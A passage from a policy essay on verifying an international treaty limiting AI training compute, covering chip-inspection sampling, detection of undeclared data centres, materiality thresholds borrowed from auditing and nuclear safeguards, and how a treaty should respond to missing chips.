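Shavit estimated how many chip inspections it would take to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detection, he arrived at about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could inspect 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

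The number of checks is proportional to the world's computing capacity divided by the size of the run. For the 20.2 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier, the same calculation gives about 154,000 checks and 154 inspectors. For runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 1,540 inspectors.

The number of inspectors would have to grow about tenfold a year, from 154 to some 15,000 after two years, if capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year. Shavit foresaw growth of this kind but expected training runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples. That does little for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. A cap on chip production would remove the growth in capacity, which is the larger of the two causes.

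He also considered what would happen if several owners each contributed a few chips to a shared run. To address this, he treated all the world's chips as a single stock, extending the national goal worldwide.

The proposal depends on chips that can keep trustworthy logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges for monitoring features built into chips. It describes six largely independent verification methods and proposes not relying on any single one. Three are technical: features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

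If the methods really are independent, combining even mediocre ones can make detection likely. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of revealing a violation give an 88% chance that at least one will reveal it. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, so nobody can yet reliably estimate their chance of revealing a violation.

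Avellar and Grunewald describe another recent idea, which is to estimate a chip's rough location from how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server nearby. Inspectors could check every connected chip this way, which could make sampling unnecessary for some purposes. They acknowledge that a determined state could defeat the method and that it doesn't work while chips are in transit or storage, so they would use it as a first check and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

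### Clusters that nobody has declared

A sample of any size covers only chips on the register. If a state never declared some of its chips, or has already moved them to a secret building, inspectors have to find the building or learn of it from someone.

The threshold of 3,250 chips is well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Three hidden clusters just below that size could together hold nearly 30,000 chips, about nine times the threshold.

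The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below that size. Four cases are very few, since a method that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the analysis does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

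Other sources are less optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centres may be effective above 50,000 chips, but expect a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says its search of public sources may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the same rate.

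These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Clymer's test measured whether software could recognise a data centre in an image, whereas Epoch AI also has to find out where to look. Scher and Thiergart considered a well-resourced state trying to avoid discovery. For that case, Koopmanschap and Barten also say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. So 10,000 is a fair estimate for a data centre that nobody is hiding, but it is too optimistic for one that a cheating state is trying to hide.

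The number of places to search also rises quickly as clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Inspectors could visit a few hundred suspicious sites over several years, but they could hardly visit 30,000.

Satellites therefore cannot make up for an unreliable chip count. At a threshold of 3,250 chips, inspectors have the best chance of noticing a loss at the declared site, before the chips are moved to an ordinary-looking building. For chips that never entered the register, inspectors would depend mainly on manufacturers' records and on people willing to give them information.

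Doubling the sample from 71 checks to 142 would raise the chance of detection at declared sites from 90% to 99%. But if a state has a second stock that inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding, it will use that one instead, and the extra checks will achieve almost nothing. Once the count at declared sites is reasonably good, a treaty body would probably gain more by assigning its next inspector to trace unlocated chips.

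It would be more honest to keep the threshold at 3,250 chips, and tell governments that an undeclared cluster of that size could go unseen, than to raise it to 10,000 so that satellites could find any cluster that meets it. Raising it would let the cost of inspections influence the threshold, as it did with the IAEA's 8 kilograms. At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips could also complete a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the limit used to derive the 3,250 figure.

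## What should follow when a count crosses the line

Suppose the threshold is 3,250 chips and inspectors find 3,300 missing. What happens next depends on the legal effect the treaty gives the threshold. The treaty could protect any state with fewer chips missing than the threshold, start an inquiry into any state with more missing, or presume that a state with more missing has violated the treaty unless it proves otherwise.

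### Safe harbour, inquiry or presumption

A safe harbour is a rule that treats everyone on the right side of a line as having complied. The three possible effects distribute the risks very differently:

| Effect of the number | Who has to prove what | Risk to an honest state | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour below it | Inspectors cannot pursue a smaller gap, whatever else they know | Very little | Free use of up to 3,249 chips |
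| Inquiry above it | Inspectors must show the gap and then a violation; the state must answer questions | Cost, disruption and exposed secrets | Time while the inquiry runs |
| Presumption of violation above it | The state must show that it did nothing wrong | Condemnation for poor records | Little, unless it has prepared false paperwork |

The safe harbour is the weakest of these, because a cheater loses almost nothing by stopping one chip short. A cluster of 3,249 H100s would finish a 90-day training run about 40 minutes later than a cluster of 3,250. The presumption is too strict, because the country with ordinary records in the earlier example had 19,000 discrepancies and would be in violation from the first count.

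At the IAEA, a discrepancy of one significant quantity (SQ) leads to an inquiry. But Bytchkov and Carlson explain that if inspectors detect no anomalies, the agency may conclude that the state has complied. If inspectors ignore smaller discrepancies, the threshold can therefore let a state avoid questions about them in practice. The IAEA's current definition of an anomaly helps to prevent this because it also covers anything that hinders the agency in reaching a conclusion, so a locked door could count as an anomaly regardless of how much material is behind it.

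The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a presumption of intent, though it applies to training rather than missing chips. If someone develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An accuser still has to show that the training took place, but not what it was for, and the clause gives the accused no way to disprove the assumption.

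A developer's purpose is hard to prove, so some rule of this kind makes sense. The nuclear agreements use a milder rule, which covers diversion "for purposes unknown" without assuming the worst. The stronger assumption matters because the draft elsewhere permits a party, as a last resort, to sabotage the hardware or attack it militarily if that party has credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence.

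Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt an old model for customer service, twice the draft treaty's limit for further training. About 65 H100s could do this in 90 days, and the treaty would presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence. Bombing the company would be hard to justify, because the treaty requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate. But the company's government could no longer use the most natural defence, that the purpose was harmless.

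Applying the same presumption to missing chips would also mean assuming that the chips are training a model. A state cannot prove what its missing chips are doing, but it can produce repair records, delivery notes and sales contracts, which inspectors do not have. The fairest rule is probably to open an inquiry at the threshold and presume a violation only if the state then withholds records or access that it controls.

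### How auditors treat small errors

Financial auditors also decide which discrepancies matter. They call an error "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. As a rule of thumb, many treat an error below 5% of a figure such as net income as immaterial. If a company earned $100 million and reported $104 million, the error would be immaterial under this rule.

Some companies took advantage of this. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained in a speech that they deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then called them too small to matter (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is staff guidance rather than a formal Commission rule.

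The bulletin accepts 5% as a first step, but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances. If the company in the example had promised its bank that it would earn at least $102 million, the $4 million error would hide a broken promise, and an investor would want to know. Under the bulletin, a small error can also be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction.

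It also treats the duty to keep accurate books as separate from the size of an error. American companies must keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and an error too small to mislead investors can still break that rule if managers made it on purpose. An auditor who finds an illegal act must generally make sure the company's audit committee knows, even if the sum is immaterial. Honest mistakes are treated more leniently, and companies need not spend large sums correcting small ones.

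According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, experts told an SEC advisory committee in 2024 that the guidance had held up well, though one of them, Lynn Turner, was its architect.

But judgement can also excuse large numbers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant told companies they need to share only "material" tax details, even when their figures meet the numerical thresholds for disclosure. In a treaty, a powerful state would use that flexibility to argue that its 5,000 missing chips were unimportant. It would be safer to let circumstances make a small gap more serious but never make a large one less serious. A state could close a large gap only by producing the chips or documents that account for them.

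### Which factors carry over to chips

Of the bulletin's factors, precision applies best here. The bulletin allows less room for error in something a company can measure exactly than in an estimate. Chips can be counted exactly, so a gap of 200 needs an explanation, even if a plutonium plant could attribute a similar percentage gap to measurement error.

The bulletin's treatment of concealment also applies here, as does its reasoning about intent. The SEC staff treated intent as evidence that an error is material, without claiming that intent makes it material, since managers who falsify a figure presumably believe that investors care about it. Likewise, anyone who forges a chip's serial number presumably expects an inspector to care about that chip, though the forger may be a thief rather than the government.

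Repeated small errors can be material together, and under the bulletin one error does not cancel another. A company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount reports the right profit but still misleads investors. Similarly, finding 500 unlisted chips should not make up for 500 listed chips that are missing.

The bulletin also gives more weight to errors in a part of the business that managers have identified as important, and inspectors could likewise give more weight to missing chips of the newest types. The bulletin's concerns about analysts' forecasts and managers' bonuses have no obvious counterpart in chip inspections.

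A treaty also needs to include refusal of access as a factor, which the bulletin does not list, because inspectors who cannot enter a building cannot tell how large the gap is. Some refusals have an honest motive, such as protecting military secrets, so the judgment should depend on whether the state offers another way to check, such as bringing the chips out for inspectors to examine.

### Material breach

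International law uses the word "material" differently. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when one party's breach lets the others suspend or end a treaty. In the official British text, published by what is now the FCDO (1980), Article 60(3) defines a material breach as either of two things:

- a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit
- a breach of a rule that is "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the agreement

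The definition contains no quantity. Whether a violation qualifies depends on which provision the state violated, so even a small violation of a central rule might qualify, but violations of minor rules would not, however large.

A chip count alone will rarely establish a material breach. It shows that the number of chips in a building doesn't match the register, which is not a repudiation of the treaty and may violate only the duty to keep accurate records. The ban on large training runs is clearly essential to the treaty, but to prove a violation of it, other governments would have to show that the chips were used in such a run. Refusing to admit inspectors could come closer to a material breach than the mismatch itself, since the treaty cannot work without inspections.

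In 1967, Ceylon objected that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material, according to AALCO, an organisation that advises Asian and African states on international law.

The United States faced the question over the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union that banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of a "violation". *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?* (2014), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted that the accusation left out the word "material", which suggested that Washington did not want to invoke Article 60. Four years later, Congress required the president to determine whether Russia was in material breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*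 (2018).

Governments may have good reason to avoid the term, because ending a treaty also frees the cheater from it. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* reports that the Reagan administration kept observing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after discovering a Soviet radar that violated it, while pressing Moscow about the radar and negotiating new agreements.

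The Convention's procedure is also slow. A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that the procedure should stop states from using an alleged breach as a pretext for escaping an inconvenient obligation. But 3,250 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so a chip treaty should include faster ones.

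### Whether to publish the threshold

If the threshold is public, a state knows how good its records have to be and can check that inspectors treat its rivals the same way. Nobody can suspect the inspectorate of choosing the number after seeing the count. The threshold would also be hard to keep secret, because anyone who knows the treaty's limit on training can calculate the number of chips.

The argument against publishing the threshold is that a cheater will stay just below it, as the companies Levitt described did. The SEC staff kept the 5% figure public and wrote that investors would generally consider it significant if managers misstated earnings up to an amount just short of a threshold. Inspectors could likewise treat repeated missing-chip counts just under 3,200 as significant, since there is no reason for honest errors to cluster there. They could also publish the threshold but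 keep their sampling plans and visit dates secret.

Cumulative totals make it harder for a state to stay below the line, as they do for material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant. In the earlier example, the state that took 500 chips a month had taken only 3,000 after six months, but its running total of chip-days already exceeded what a 10²⁵ FLOP run requires.

But honest errors accumulate too. The country with ordinary records still had 950 unexplained chips after staff had resolved 95% of the discrepancies. If all of those chips were assumed to be working, they could supply the computation for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 308 days. If the country with better records also resolved 95% of its discrepancies, it would have only about 43 unexplained chips, which would need more than 18 years. A cumulative total is therefore a reasonable basis for opening an inquiry but a poor basis for presuming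 guilt, at least until most countries keep good records.

### A response ladder

A treaty could combine these ideas in a series of responses agreed in advance. The following example assumes a threshold of 3,250 chips, and its numbers are illustrative:

| Response | What starts it | What the state must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of records | Any missing chip | Find the chip or document what happened to it | 30 days |
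| Joint inquiry | 325 chips still unexplained, or small gaps that keep recurring | Open its records and search together with inspectors | 14 days |
| Urgent inspection | 3,250 missing chips, or forgery or refused access at any number | Admit inspectors to the sites they name | 24 hours for access, then 5 days for results |
| Referral | 3,250 chips still unexplained, or continued obstruction | Answer to the treaty's governing council | 2 days for the council to meet |

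Small gaps can wait, because 325 chips would need about two and a half years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A gap of 3,250 chips goes straight to urgent inspection. The case then reaches the council in eight days, which leaves governments six of the 14 days that the earlier calculations allowed for a response. For a loss of 30,000 chips, this schedule would be too slow, so inspectors would have to alert governments on the first day.

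The 24-hour deadline comes from Scher and colleagues. In their draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack on the hardware.

Their procedure has a serious weakness. An inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Under the ladder above, the inspection would begin automatically, and the council could stop it only by a vote that excluded the accused state. The two countries might not sign a treaty with that rule, but without it the ladder would not work against the states with the most chips.

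### Two hundred forgeries and a full warehouse

Suppose inspectors examine part of a data centre and find 200 dummy units with forged serial numbers in place of real chips. The 200 missing chips are 6% of the threshold and would need four years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the response depended only on the number missing, the operator would have 30 days to correct its records.

The forgery justifies an urgent inspection instead. Inspectors have found 200 fakes, but if they tested a random tenth of the chips, there are probably about 2,000 in all. Any earlier counts that relied on the same labels are now doubtful too. Inspectors should retest the site using the cryptographic keys built into the chips, then check other sites with the same operator or supplier.

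Inspectors should not assume that the government is responsible, because 200 H100s were worth about $6 million at 2025 prices, enough to tempt an ordinary criminal. An innocent government would have good reason to open the company's records and help trace the chips. If it did, the case could end with a prosecution and better security. If the government blocked the inspection, the council should take up the case even though only 200 chips were known to be missing.

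Suppose a count at another site is 5,000 chips short. The operator says the missing chips are in a warehouse, which is one possible explanation for Megaspeed's gap too. Inspectors last verified the chips 60 days ago. Allowing ten days for setup, the chips could have done 250,000 chip-days of secret work since then, and would need only about eight and a half more days to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors therefore cannot wait 30 days to check the operator's explanation, even though it may well be true.

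They enter the warehouse the next day, scan all 5,000 serial numbers and switch on 50 chips chosen at random. If 325 of the 5,000 were dummies, a sample of 50 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. All 50 work, so the chips are almost certainly there.

Inspectors still have to find out where the chips were during the 60 days, because a state could have used them elsewhere and then put them in storage. Dated delivery notes and unbroken factory seals would settle this. The 250,000 chip-days should stay in the running total unless inspectors get such evidence. If they do, the remaining offence is that the operator moved chips without notice, which calls for a correction and perhaps a fine. The larger gap then gets the milder response, much as Japan's 70 kilograms of plutonium drew a milder response than North Korea's 90 grams.

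### Leftover uncertainty

Even a well-run inquiry will leave some chips unexplained, and that can endanger the treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

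Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, expects something similar with AI. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, and the demand increases the state's fear of espionage. Better monitoring may not help, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's secrets.

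A politician who disliked the treaty could, for example, describe the 950 unexplained chips as a secret training run already under way, and nobody could prove otherwise. Daley recommends that governments agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, and that experts test the inspection methods and publish their error ranges. If governments had said before the first count that they expected about 950 unexplained chips, the figure would be harder to use against the treaty.

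The doubt would still be reasonable, because a state could hide real thefts among the 950. Daley acknowledges that no procedure can take the politics out of deciding how much verification is enough. He also has in mind a modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs but accept no cap on capability. The aim of such an agreement is early warning, which makes some remaining doubt easier to accept.

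People who share the view of Scher and colleagues that not even one superintelligence can be allowed to appear will find this much harder to accept. For them, a small chance that the missing chips are training a dangerous model may outweigh the harm from almost any response. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets a party act on its own evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. A frightened government could then attack a data centre over what turned out to be a clerical error. To reduce that risk, the treaty could require an urgent inspection before any attack based on a chip count, unless the accused state refused the inspection.
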